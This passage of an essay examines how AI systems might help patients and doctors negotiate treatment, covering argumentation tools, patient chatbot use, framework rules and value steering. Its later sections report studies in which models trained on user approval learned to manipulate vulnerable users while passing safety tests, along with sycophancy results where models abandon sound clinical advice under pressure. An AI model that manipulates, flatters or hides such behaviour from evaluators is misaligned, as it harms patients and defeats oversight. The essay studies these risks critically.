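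A doctor's apparent preference can also reflect evidence, habit, financial interest or conscience. If a surgeon favours an operation because she gets better results with it, those results are relevant evidence. If she favours it out of habit, as the surgeon in Rapid City may have done with breast removal, she has no claim to a compromise with the patient. A doctor should disclose any financial interest in a treatment, and an objection of conscience is a reason to refer the patient to a colleague.

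Clinicians can reasonably trade some of their own interests, mostly their time. The bus driver might want a phone call every week while the clinic can manage one a month, and they could settle on every two weeks. Ordinary bargaining like this is a small part of choosing a treatment.

It is also strange for the agent to guess at a patient's preferences when it could ask her and she would be willing to answer. Lin and colleagues add the guessing because patients and busy doctors often fail to express what they want. But a patient who gives way on everything may be frightened or deferential, and the agent would conclude that she doesn't much mind.

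### Reasons that attack other reasons

Argumentation systems work with reasons instead of offers. The simplest kind has a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. It accepts an argument if accepted arguments defeat everything that attacks it. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024) gives a template for medical arguments, in which the doctor and patient should consider a treatment because it promotes a goal for a patient with certain characteristics. Answering yes to any of the template's three questions creates an attack on the argument: has the treatment already failed for this patient, has it caused side effects, and does anything about the patient rule it out?

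For the bus driver, the argument for insulin is that it would lower his blood sugar, and the argument against it is that it could make him faint at the wheel. He could start it while he is on leave and not driving, so insulin becomes an option again for those two weeks. A patient can follow this reasoning much more easily than a satisfaction score of 0.76, and can say which step is wrong. Language models can also supply the arguments. In *ArgMed-Agents* (2024), they discuss a clinical decision, and the discussion produces a graph showing which arguments attack which others.

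The hard part is deciding how a preference should affect one argument's attack on another. *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation* (Čyras and Oliveira, 2019) uses the example of a patient with bleeding in the stomach or gut. One guideline recommends a drug from the family that includes aspirin, to reduce clotting, and another advises against aspirin because it worsens such bleeding. In the paper's system, a preference can reverse an attack. If only aspirin is available and the patient insists on medication, the system recommends aspirin. If the patient has no preference, the clinician's priorities decide, and a clinician who cares more about avoiding bleeding will withhold it.

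The system usefully keeps the patient's and clinician's preferences separate, but it divides them oddly. The patient ranks actions and the clinician ranks goals, although it is usually the patient who should say which goals matter most and the clinician who knows which actions serve them. As a result, a bleeding patient can get aspirin by insisting on it. Čyras and Oliveira do say that both rankings should come from a discussion between patient and doctor. A safer system would remove dangerous treatments before considering anyone's preferences.

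*Logic Programming on Knowledge Graph Networks And its Application in Medical Domain* (2026) describes Consult, a platform that combines test results, the patient's preferences and doctors' explanations. Its stated aim is for each decision to balance the two sides' preferences.

Argumentation also favours people who can defend what they want. A patient who says "I just don't want it" gives no reason, so a program could easily treat the refusal as defeated. Patients don't need a good reason to refuse treatment, so the designers would have to make refusals immune to attack.

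### How patients already use chatbots with their doctors

Many people already use chatbots for health without a clinic providing them. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 US adults. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. These include getting information about treatments (22%), learning more about a doctor's diagnosis (22%) and deciding whether to see a doctor (15%). Almost half of these users find the information very or extremely helpful, and only 5% find it of little or no help.

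The survey can't show how many people use chatbots to negotiate, because none of the eight reasons it covered was working out what matters to them or preparing to disagree with a doctor. Chatbot use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over, who face serious treatment decisions much more often.

In the diary study *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 25 patients in China recorded their use of language models and their contact with doctors for four weeks. Of the 587 diary entries, 478 described consulting only a model, 29 only a clinician and 80 both.

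Some of these patients did negotiate. One woman's doctor recommended red-light and ozone therapy for vaginitis. According to the model she consulted, one seven-day round was enough and more could damage the tissue. She decided to have one round and to ask for another medicine if the doctor wanted to continue, and the doctor accepted this. She negotiated only the length of the treatment, but a good adviser might have questioned whether she should have it at all, because US regulations describe ozone as a toxic gas with no known useful medical application.

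Another woman, who had an overgrowth of the womb lining, said her doctor told her to schedule surgery that day or lose the bed. She wanted time to think and to talk to the model and her family. "I feel that the initiative is in my own hands," she told the researchers. Whether the delay was wise depends on how urgent the operation was and when the next bed came free, and the model probably lacked that information.

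The models could also influence what patients reported. One patient learned the typical symptoms of a middle-ear infection from a model and suspected that she had one. When the doctor asked whether she was sure about a symptom, she said yes, so he checked again and confirmed the infection. But learning symptoms from a model could also lead a patient to report ones she doesn't have.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the models gave patients more power in dealing with doctors. The diaries support this as an account of how patients felt, but can't show that patients got better treatment, and the researchers deliberately did not correct wrong advice. The participants were also unusual in that their average age was 25, almost all had a degree, and all had used language models before. The researchers left out ten people whose entries were too brief or irrelevant, some of whom may have found the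 models less useful.

### Adviser, tool or go-between

The people in the diary study used the AI as **the patient's adviser**. In *Your Doctor Is Being Told to Listen*, Elwyn (2026), who also led the work on the three-talk model, advises patients to ask a chatbot for their options, not for the answer, and then use it to think through what they would give up with each. Like Slovic, Elwyn thinks that people often form their preferences while deciding, and so doubts the cardiologist Harlan Krumholz's prediction that AI will collect patients' priorities and recommend whatever fits them. Elwyn considers the chatbot useful for "a rehearsal" before patients work out their preferences with someone who knows them. Such an adviser can openly take the patient's side, but it may lack the medical record and can easily give in to the patient.

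As **the clinician's tool**, the AI works from the record, and a doctor checks its output before acting on it. Most patients seem to prefer a doctor in charge. Maris, Koçar and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, interviewed 24 people with a heart condition that could kill them suddenly, an implanted defibrillator to prevent this, or both. Most thought that using AI to predict risk was mainly the doctor's business. They became more worried when the AI took an active part in the decision, and all rejected consulting an AI without a doctor. In a larger survey, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. The weakness of this position is that the hospital chooses the tool, so the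 patient has to trust priorities he can't see.

An AI can also act as **a party between them**, talking to both and carrying proposals back and forth. Triberti and colleagues foresee three problems with this "third wheel":

- Decisions could stall while people argue about a recommendation or wait for a doctor to confirm it.
- Doctors might squeeze a patient's vague complaint into categories that the software can process.
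- Patients might not know whose opinion to follow when doctor and AI disagree.

Triberti and colleagues wrote before language models could handle a rambling description of feeling unwell, so the worry about categories applies less now. The confusion over authority is probably worse, because today's systems are more fluent.

A go-between also has to decide whether to pass on what a patient tells it in confidence. Suppose the bus driver admits that he often skips his tablets. If the system tells his doctor, he may be less open next time. If it doesn't, she may prescribe a stronger drug because she thinks the tablets have failed. Before he starts talking, the system should at least tell him what it will pass on.

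Separate roles are probably safer. The patient would have an adviser that works only for him, the doctor would have her own tool, and the two people would negotiate with each other. Lin and colleagues' design is sound in this respect because it gives each side its own agent. But patients with poor advisers, or none, would be at a disadvantage. In Pew's August report, 44% of college graduates used chatbots for health, compared with 23% of people with a high school education or less. Clinics could reduce the gap by lending patients an adviser, as long as it didn't report back to the clinic.

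### Rules for the conversation

Whatever position the AI takes, somebody has to decide how the negotiation will run. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, published in October 2026, groups the requirements into five domains. Here they are with the bus driver as an example:

| Domain | Question to answer | The driver's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of role and influence | How did the AI affect the recommendation? | It proposed semaglutide instead of insulin |
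| Verification and contestability | Who checked its output, and how can the patient challenge it? | The doctor compared it with his record, and he can question her about it |
| Direct preference elicitation | Whose preferences shaped the plan? | His own, as he stated them |
| Actionable uncertainty and revisability | What is still unknown, and when will they look again? | Whether semaglutide is enough, which a test in three months will show |
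| Distributed accountability and continuity | Who does what next? | A named nurse calls him with the result |

Nobody has tested the framework, and the paper presents it as a proposition for others to test. It draws on 21 sources, and one author did all the coding. It works well as a checklist but leaves several difficult choices open.

#### Deadlock and handover

A patient can end a deadlock by refusing treatment, and a doctor can end one by declining to prescribe, but software should not be able to do either. A deadlock is still harmful, because the driver's blood sugar stays at 10.1% while the disagreement continues. The system should therefore refer the disagreement to a person after a fixed number of attempts to resolve it, with a date for the next decision.

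Under the framework, the first step is to find out what the disagreement is about. It could be the facts, the patient's values, the use of his data, distrust of automation or the lack of a way to manage without AI, and each needs a different response. If it is about facts, consulting an outside source or a second clinician would be a better way to settle it than asking the model again. In a test of ten language models cited in the framework, asking "Are you sure?" without giving new information made diagnoses less accurate overall.

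Some situations need a person's attention immediately, such as signs of an emergency, severe distress or a wish to change a prescribed medicine. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that a Florida man sued OpenAI in July, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly led to his death after a blood clot in the lung. In October, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy who died after tapering off her medication sued, alleging that the AI's advice was dangerous and inaccurate. These are only allegations, but pace and dose are things patients want to negotiate, and mistakes with some drugs can be fatal.

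A handover also requires someone to be available to respond. Triberti and colleagues imagine a patient whose AI recommends stopping a drug because a wearable device has detected side effects, but who can't reach the doctor to ask whether this is right. Before a system refers someone to a clinic at eleven at night, it should check whether anyone there will answer.

#### Relatives and memory

Relatives can help a patient think through a decision, but they can also talk over him. The framework lets the patient decide how involved they should be, which is a good starting point. A system could also talk to the patient alone at least once and record separately what each person said. It is less clear what the system should do if the driver's wife mentions privately that he has started getting dizzy at work.

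One patient in the diary study complained that the model couldn't remember her questions from the day before and often contradicted its earlier advice. But a system that remembers everything may hold people to old decisions. If the record contains only "refuses insulin", clinicians may still be acting on it years later. Adding "because he drives a bus" lets the system raise the question again when he retires. Argumentation systems are well suited to this, since they store each decision with its reasons and can reopen it when a reason no longer applies. Patients should also be able to read, correct and delete what the system has stored. About a quarter of those who use chatbots for health told Pew they would be not too or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with one.

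#### Disclosure and responsibility

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of US adults think it is very or extremely important for providers to disclose when they use AI. The framework bases the amount of detail on how much the AI influences the decision, so a spelling aid needs no discussion, but a risk estimate that changes the recommended treatment does. In a negotiation, the patient also needs to know who runs the system, which treatments it may not propose and who set those limits. The bus driver might have asked for an option his doctor had excluded if he had known that the system could propose only certain treatments.

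Italy has moved towards requiring this. Law 132 of 2025 gives patients a right to information about the use of AI in their care, and leaves decisions to health professionals rather than to the software. The consent law of 2017 still applies, and it bases treatment on the patient's consent and counts time spent communicating as part of care. The European Union's AI Act adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Health software is not automatically high-risk, because the classification depends on the software's intended purpose. A general chatbot could therefore be exempt from these duties even if it influences a patient's decision as much as a hospital's system would.

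Responsibility for a negotiated plan is hard to assign because several people shaped it. Leaving aside whether an AI can be responsible for anything, the framework assigns responsibility by tracing who actually made each decision. In the driver's case, the doctor would be responsible for the treatments she allowed and the plan she approved. The clinic would be responsible for choosing the system, monitoring it and giving her enough time to check its work, since a doctor with two minutes to review a long conversation can't really supervise the system. The developer would be responsible for faults in the product.

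This division works only if the clinic supplied the system. When a patient arrives with a plan he worked out at home with a chatbot, his doctor hasn't seen the limits the chatbot worked within or the reasons it gave. The framework advises her to treat the material as part of his history and ask what he typed, what the full answer was and whether he has already acted on it. She can then take responsibility for her response. The lawsuits against OpenAI may help settle who is responsible for the advice itself.

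## When the conversation changes what the patient wants

The bus driver with diabetes became more open to insulin once the system told him that his father had probably lost his foot because of years of high blood sugar. If the system had instead kept returning to the subject until he was too tired to argue, he might have accepted the same plan, but this would have been **steering**, which means influencing a patient's values or choice by means other than relevant reasons or information. If it had responded to his growing annoyance by agreeing that insulin was to blame, that would have been **sycophancy**, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests.

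Steering a patient and sycophantically giving in to her are opposite failures, and correcting one can make the other worse. A model trained to hold its position may wear down a patient who has a good reason to refuse, while one trained to defer may withdraw a warning she needs. A good adviser changes its recommendation when it learns what the patient values, but it doesn't change its account of the evidence just because she is upset or persistent.

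It is harder to say how much persuasion is acceptable. Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, had GPT-4 write conversations in the style of each of the Emanuels' four models, including the deliberative doctor who argues about values. They warn that it isn't clear whether a language model told to persuade would give balanced reasons or exploit the patient's biases.

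### Can a neutral question push?

A system may influence patients even if nobody tells it to persuade them. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, are mostly hopeful about language models, and think they could help people understand an operation and apply their values before consenting to it. But they warn that a model could push patients towards a particular ranking of values through the questions it asks and their order. For example, asking the woman with the slow-growing tumour how much function she would give up for seven more months assumes she would give up some, which could decide the matter for her if she is still forming her view.

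Their paper is a philosophical argument and does not test whether this happens. Allen and colleagues also explain that simply comparing the choices of patients who talk to a model with those of patients who don't would not settle the question, because the model may have steered patients or helped them understand their options. They therefore suggest checking five things: whether the choice fits values the patient expressed earlier, whether it is stable, and whether the patient remembers the key facts, feels the decision was their own, and can explain it in terms of their own priorities.

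A skilled manipulator could pass most of these checks. A patient who has adopted the system's priorities may stand by her choice, explain it fluently and feel in control. The comparison with her earlier values is the check most likely to expose steering, but it would also flag a patient who changed her mind for good reasons.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a supposedly neutral conversation changes people's values. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers with real dilemmas, such as a young man who provides most of the care for a sibling with a learning disability and wants to move out. Before writing about one of the dilemmas, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma.

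After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. Compared with reading, the conversations shifted people towards personal concerns, such as achievement and freedom, and away from social ones, such as security and caring for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, a small to medium effect, and all three models moved people in the same direction. The shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma. How people rated the AI did not predict how much their values shifted, so asking patients whether they liked or trusted a system won't reveal whether it influenced them.

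This doesn't prove that the models steered anyone. The fixed text only restated considerations from the dilemma, while a conversation could raise new ones, and some people may have changed their priorities for good reasons. Also, nobody was making a medical decision of their own. Still, a system that records a patient's values right after a long conversation may record them when they are least typical.

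### When changing the patient pays

So far the influence has been accidental. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that a system could also learn to change people's values because doing so earns it a higher score. Most training methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same. If preferences can change and the system can influence them, designers have to decide which ones count.

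Let R(v, a) be how good action a is according to values v. Over three weeks, the system takes actions a₁, a₂ and a₃ while the patient's values go from v₁ to v₂ to v₃, and she ends up with v_end. Three obvious standards give different totals:

| Whose judgement counts | Total score |
|---|---|
| The patient at the start | R(v₁, a₁) + R(v₁, a₂) + R(v₁, a₃) |
| The patient at each moment | R(v₁, a₁) + R(v₂, a₂) + R(v₃, a₃) |
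| The patient at the end | R(v_end, a₁) + R(v_end, a₂) + R(v_end, a₃) |

Judging the system by the patient's **initial values** gives it no credit for satisfying values it has created, but can also hold the patient to wants that harm him or that he no longer has. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants at the outset, when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If he believed that he must stay indoors to avoid panic attacks, the chatbot would help him stay indoors, and a recovery that he would later be glad of would not count as a success. The same standard could keep a cancer patient on gruelling treatment long after he had come to hate it, because he once wanted every possible treatment.

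**Current values** avoid that problem but create a reason to change the patient. Imagine a woman who wants to walk again after a stroke and rates her care out of 10 each week. Physiotherapy is hard, so she gives it 5. The system could instead spend the first week talking her out of wanting to walk. She would rate that week 1, but afterwards she would be content with an easy programme and give it 8. Over n weeks the totals are:

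physiotherapy: 5n

changing her goal: 1 + 8(n − 1) = 8n − 7

Changing her goal scores higher from the third week onwards. A system that planned only two weeks ahead wouldn't try to change her goal, but shorter planning isn't a general solution, because a system that plans only for today's conversation can score higher by giving false reassurance, even if the patient stops trusting it next month.

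Judging the system by the patient's **later values** gives it the most freedom. Suppose it persuades the widower with failing kidneys that dialysis would ruin his daughter's life. He refuses treatment, and in his last week he is certain he was right. Judged by his final values, the system did well, even though he at first wanted to try dialysis and his daughter had offered to help.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find problems with all of them. The most cautious allows an action only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of values she could come to hold. Under this rule, the system might have to withhold physiotherapy from the stroke patient, because she could stop caring about walking and would then see only the effort. Doing nothing also isn't neutral in medicine, since a patient who gets no help from software may get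 the treatment her surgeon prefers.

These are toy examples, but a later experiment trained real language models in a similar situation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded a small model for approval from simulated users. Some users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. These users had already made up their minds, and the model learned to encourage them, a form of sycophancy. Others were unsure whether to do something harmful, and the model learned to steer them by leaving out the risks so that more of them went ahead.

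When only 2% of the simulated therapy users were easily swayed, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so an ordinary safety test could easily miss the problem. Adding safety training did little to reduce the manipulation but improved the model's scores on safety tests, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues used a 2024 model and simulated users, so the results don't show how often today's products do this, but they are a strong reason not to train a medical adviser on patients' approval.

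### How far AI has moved health decisions

Experiments with real people have found smaller effects, mostly when researchers told the AI to persuade. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 915 adults who had never been screened for bowel cancer. Each read an unrelated story, an expert leaflet or a message from GPT-4.1, or talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have each of two tests, a stool test and a colonoscopy, within a year. Compared with the story, the chatbot raised the stool test rating by 13.8 points, the single message by 12.9 and the leaflet by 7.5. For colonoscopy, the AI did no better than the leaflet.

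Both tests are acceptable for people at average risk, so the choice is preference-sensitive, and the AI seems to have pushed people toward one of them. Two clinicians checked 100 of its messages between them and judged them all accurate. A system can therefore favour one option through what it emphasises, even when all its statements are accurate. The single messages relied more on social pressure, such as responsibility to one's family, than on facts, and the chatbot spent little time exploring people's values. The AI's influence may have suited people who would hate a colonoscopy, but the trial did not measure this.

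Such effects can fade. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,297 parents whose children were not, or might not be, vaccinated. The chatbots received each parent's main reason for holding back and instructions to encourage vaccination. Parents' intentions to vaccinate rose immediately, but no more than with government leaflets. After 45 days the chatbots' effect had gone, while the leaflets still had a modest effect. Neither increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated.

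A patient in an emergency department may have to decide long before any effect fades. In the resuscitation trial by Yu and colleagues, 189 people with advanced cancer read advice about life-sustaining treatment from a senior clinician, ChatGPT-5.0 Mini or DeepSeek. The researchers then compared how much patients' scores on a scale of care preferences had changed:

| Source of advice | Difference from clinician's advice | 95% confidence interval |
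|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.0 Mini | 0.349 points | −0.237 to 0.935 |
| DeepSeek | −0.095 points | −0.750 to 0.560 |

The researchers had decided to call AI advice "non-inferior" if its effect was no more than 1.7 points below the clinician's, and both models passed easily. But this test treats moving patients' preferences as a success in itself. An AI that moved them much further than the clinician did would also have passed, although the confidence intervals suggest that neither model moved them that far.

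Every patient received advice, so the trial can't show how much of any change the advice caused. It also did not measure whether the new preferences suited patients better than the old ones. The paper's conclusion says the models increased patient satisfaction, but satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.578). In the trial, these models' written advice affected preferences about as much as one clinician's did, which is reassuring only if the clinician's advice was good for patients.

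### When the model gives in

The evidence of sycophancy is stronger, though it comes from simulated conversations. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, wrote 450 cases from clinical guidance about older adults, children and animals. A simulated caregiver either asked neutral questions or pressed for a clinically worse option, for up to five turns. The table covers cases in which the model's first answer to a neutral question was appropriate, and shows how often it gave inappropriate advice by the fifth turn:

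| Model | Neutral questions | Caregiver wants worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most failures came after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed them. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate rose from 7.1% on the first reply to 42.0% after one follow-up and 70.2% by the end of the conversation. In one case it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, while still stating its objections.

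The true effect may be much smaller, because another language model judged the conversations. When two medical trainees rated a sample of them, pressure raised the failure rate by 20.0 percentage points in one trainee's ratings and 16.7 in the other's. In the model's ratings of the same sample, the increase was 46.7 points.

Mishra and colleagues also compared patients with caregivers, using 112 cases about older people who could have asked for advice themselves. Pressure raised the failure rate by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 when it came from an adult child. A patient who is able to make decisions may turn down the better treatment, so some of the models' "failures" with patients may have been respect for a refusal. The similar result for caregivers is worrying because an adult child should speak for what the parent wants and has no right to put their own wishes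 first. When models gave in to a caregiver, they asked about the patient's wishes or suggested checking them only 12.6% of the time.

A user can also influence the answer without asking for anything. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked positive and negative versions of the same question, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Across 6,614 pairs of questions, they compared what the answers concluded from the trials:

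| | Same positive question twice | Positive and negative versions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 76.2% agreement | 72.0% agreement |
| Four-turn conversations | 78.4% agreement | 70.7% agreement |

Overall, the wording made a difference of about four points, and the gap nearly doubled in longer conversations, where the user also mentioned friends' experiences and online testimonials. A frightened patient who keeps asking what is wrong with a treatment could therefore get a different account of the evidence than a hopeful patient would. But when Yun and colleagues repeated exactly the same question, the models reached different conclusions about a quarter of the time, which is a bigger problem than the wording. Some of these differences were probably mild, since "uncertain" and "better" counted as a disagreement.

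Models also change their answers to agree with doctors. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a made-up clinician's opinion led models to abandon about 30% of their initially correct decisions. An AI that carries proposals between patient and doctor could misrepresent the evidence to agree with either of them.

### Safeguards

**Balancing the order and wording of the options** is the easiest safeguard, and the McNeil experiment on lung cancer shows why wording matters. Allen and colleagues propose monitoring the order in which a system presents options, how much it emphasises each one, its follow-up questions and its use of loaded language. A clinic could also randomise the order and check whether more patients choose surgery when it comes first. Telling a model to be neutral is not enough, because the models in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues were told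 to be neutral and people's values still shifted.

The system can **restate the patient's values and ask her to correct any errors**, an approach that *From Weights to Words* tested to some extent outside medicine. This works better against misunderstandings than against steering, since a patient whose values have shifted will approve a summary of the new ones. The system should therefore summarize her values before it discusses any treatments and again afterward, then show her the two summaries side by side.

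The system could **argue the opposite case**, for example by making the best case for surgery before the woman with the tumour settles on surveillance. This could expose a weak reason, and it would suit the man in Singapore who found his planning agent too agreeable. But it could also pressure someone who has already thought hard, so the system should ask permission and do it only once. This approach hasn't been tested for treatment decisions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers one way to test it. It compares how models change people's political views with how views change in Deliberative Polls, where people discuss an issue using balanced information.

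**Waiting and asking again** has the best indirect support, because the shift in values faded within one session and the chatbots' effect on vaccination plans was gone after 45 days. But neither study tested a delay as a safeguard, and some patients can't wait. Fading also doesn't prove that the original influence was bad, since parents became less keen on vaccination again even though the facts in its favour hadn't changed.

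Using one system to ask patients about their values and another to recommend treatment removes the incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe, provided the first system isn't rewarded when the patient accepts a treatment. It would also make it harder for a company that profits from an operation to shape the answers that lead to it. ED GOAL-AI already asks about values without recommending anything, but nobody has compared it with a version that does both. Separating the systems won't prevent accidental influence, and they may share the same default values if they run on the same model.

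Researchers have directly tested two other safeguards. Mishra and colleagues told models giving advice about children to put the child's care first while acknowledging the parent's preferences. When parents pressed for the worse option, this instruction reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate from 40.1% to 32.4% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 56.7% to 42.1%, so most of the failures remained.

The other is a warning to users. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a warning given before conversations in which a model tried to change people's views. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a biased writing assistant in which warnings did not help. A warning could also make patients distrust good advice, so researchers should measure both the protection and the distrust it produces before clinics rely on it.

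### Telling influence from steering

A workable test would check whether the same reasons would have changed the patient's mind if the system had presented them in another order or tone, and whether she still stands by the change once she has seen how it came about.

Developers can answer the first question only for groups of patients, by varying the order, tone and amount of repetition while keeping the facts the same. If these variations change what people choose, the system is steering some of them. To address the second, the system could return to the patient after a few days and show her what she said she valued before, what she says now, the parts of the conversation that came between, and the best case for her earlier view. This is less demanding than the most cautious standard, because it considers only the patient's actual views, not every view she might come to hold. Patients could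 also say at the start how much persuasion they are willing to accept, which Zohny and colleagues discuss settling with a doctor.

The bus driver would probably pass this test, because the fact about his father's foot would matter to him whatever order the facts came in, and he is unlikely to mind having learned it. The widower might well change his mind if he saw that the system had mentioned the burden on his daughter six times and never suggested asking her about it.

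The test works badly when a patient needs calming down. Suppose a man needs a new heart valve but is too frightened to discuss it. The system speaks slowly, lets him talk about his mother's death in hospital, and returns to the operation the next day, when he agrees to it. He had all the facts from the beginning, and a brisker system with the same facts would not have got his agreement. This therefore counts as steering under the first question, though most people, including the patient, would call it good care. Developers could make an exception for influence that helps a patient think clearly, but then somebody has to judge whether he is thinking more clearly or has just become easier to persuade.

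## Whether the limit lies in design or in something more basic

Some medical chatbots give in to pressure or sway people with their questions, but this may only be because nobody has built a good one yet. On an optimistic view, nothing basic stops an AI from learning a patient's aspirations and negotiating treatment, and the interaction just needs to be designed well. Designers would have to decide which questions the system asks, when it stops asking, what it shows the patient and when it brings in a doctor.

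This view makes two claims. The claim that nothing basic stands in the way is false if the job includes something a good doctor can do but no AI could, however its makers built it. The claim about interaction is false if systems that converse very well still give patients unsuitable advice, because the fault lies in the model or in the clinic that runs it. One bad chatbot refutes neither claim, so it helps to sort limits by what would remove them:

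| Limit on | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any adviser | A good doctor faces it too | Nobody can be sure how the widower will feel after a year of dialysis |
| Any AI | Doctors don't face it, and no better machine would remove it | Some philosophers think a machine can never share a patient's fear |
| Present models | A better model would not have it | A model drops sound advice after the third complaint |
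| The setting | More time or money, or different incentives, would remove it | A doctor has two minutes to check a plan |

Limits that apply to any adviser also apply to every AI, so strictly speaking they are basic rather than a matter of design. But doctors help patients despite these limits, so the limits are no reason to think that an AI couldn't.

### Reading values from behaviour

If the woman with the slow-growing tumour turns down surgery, she may care most about her independence and be choosing well, or she may want above all to live long and be choosing badly because operations terrify her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system can never settle such questions from behaviour alone.

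They describe a person with three things. R says how good each action is for her in each situation. π is what she actually does in each situation. The planner, p, turns her values into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes:

p(R) = π

Even if the system knows π perfectly, it still has to work out R. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any behaviour and any values, some planner connects the two. The proof is one line long, because p could be a planner that produces π whatever R is. All of these explanations therefore fit the woman's behaviour:

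- She has ordinary human values and makes ordinary human mistakes.
- She wants nothing at all and just happens to act this way.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of what she does and gets it wrong every time.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the facts, as scientists usually do, makes things worse here. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, the last three explanations are about as simple as possible, since they need little more than a description of what she does. The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step without proving it. Reversing both her values and her planner adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity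 to tell a good account of her values from its exact opposite.

Asking the patient doesn't solve the problem, because her answers are also behaviour, and the program has to assume how reliable they are. She might say that her weight on length of life is above 5/6. If people answer correctly 80% of the time, her reply raises the chance that this is true from 17% to 44%. If they answer correctly only 20% of the time, it lowers the chance to 5%. The program can't work out how to interpret her answers from more answers alone.

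This limit applies to any adviser, including doctors. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result applies to people too, and that people cope because they share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. A language model has a rich source of these assumptions in its training text, which is full of people explaining, excusing and criticising one another's choices.

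The limit still matters to developers because people's assumptions about behaviour and rationality vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. A developer who decides which refusals a system should treat as fear and which as expressions of values is making a value judgement that no amount of patient data can replace.

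### When there is no settled value to find

If people form some of their preferences while answering questions, a patient will sometimes have no existing preference for the system to find. Doctors face the same problem, as would any adviser. The system therefore has to help the patient form a view as well as find out what she already thinks.

In the Harvard Gazette's *It’s inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*, Rebecca Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, says that a young person who wouldn't want to live without his legs may feel differently a year after losing them. She adds that depression is common in some cancers, and that patients who want to end their lives tend to change their minds once their symptoms are treated. But people who have long lived with a progressive disease such as ALS often know when they have reached their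 limit. All of these patients might tell a system "I don't want to live like this", and it should respond differently to each. It could learn to ask how long they have felt this way, and to have a clinician check for depression.

But Brendel is less hopeful about using language models to work out what a patient would have wanted, and gives respect as the reason. *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, a 2024 commentary on the proposal to predict patients' wishes from their writing, similarly argues that autonomy involves consciousness, subjectivity and free will, so only another autonomous agent can fully respect it. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* argues that patients can justifiably expect mutual recognition from whoever treats them, and that a chatbot can't provide it.

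Patients seem able to form values without someone who recognises them as a person. If they weren't, this would be a limit on any AI. The widower could work out a good deal about dialysis by keeping a diary, which involves no such recognition. He does need people to take his conclusion seriously, but his doctor and daughter can do that after he has talked to a system.

### Whether the adviser has to feel anything

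The best-known argument for a limit on any AI concerns empathy. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, conclude that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both", and that better design can't help. Their argument has three main premises:

1. Patients do better when they sense that a clinician is following their emotions as they talk.
2. Real empathy requires emotions and a motive to help, which no AI can have.
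3. Imitating empathy misleads patients and lowers what they expect from people.

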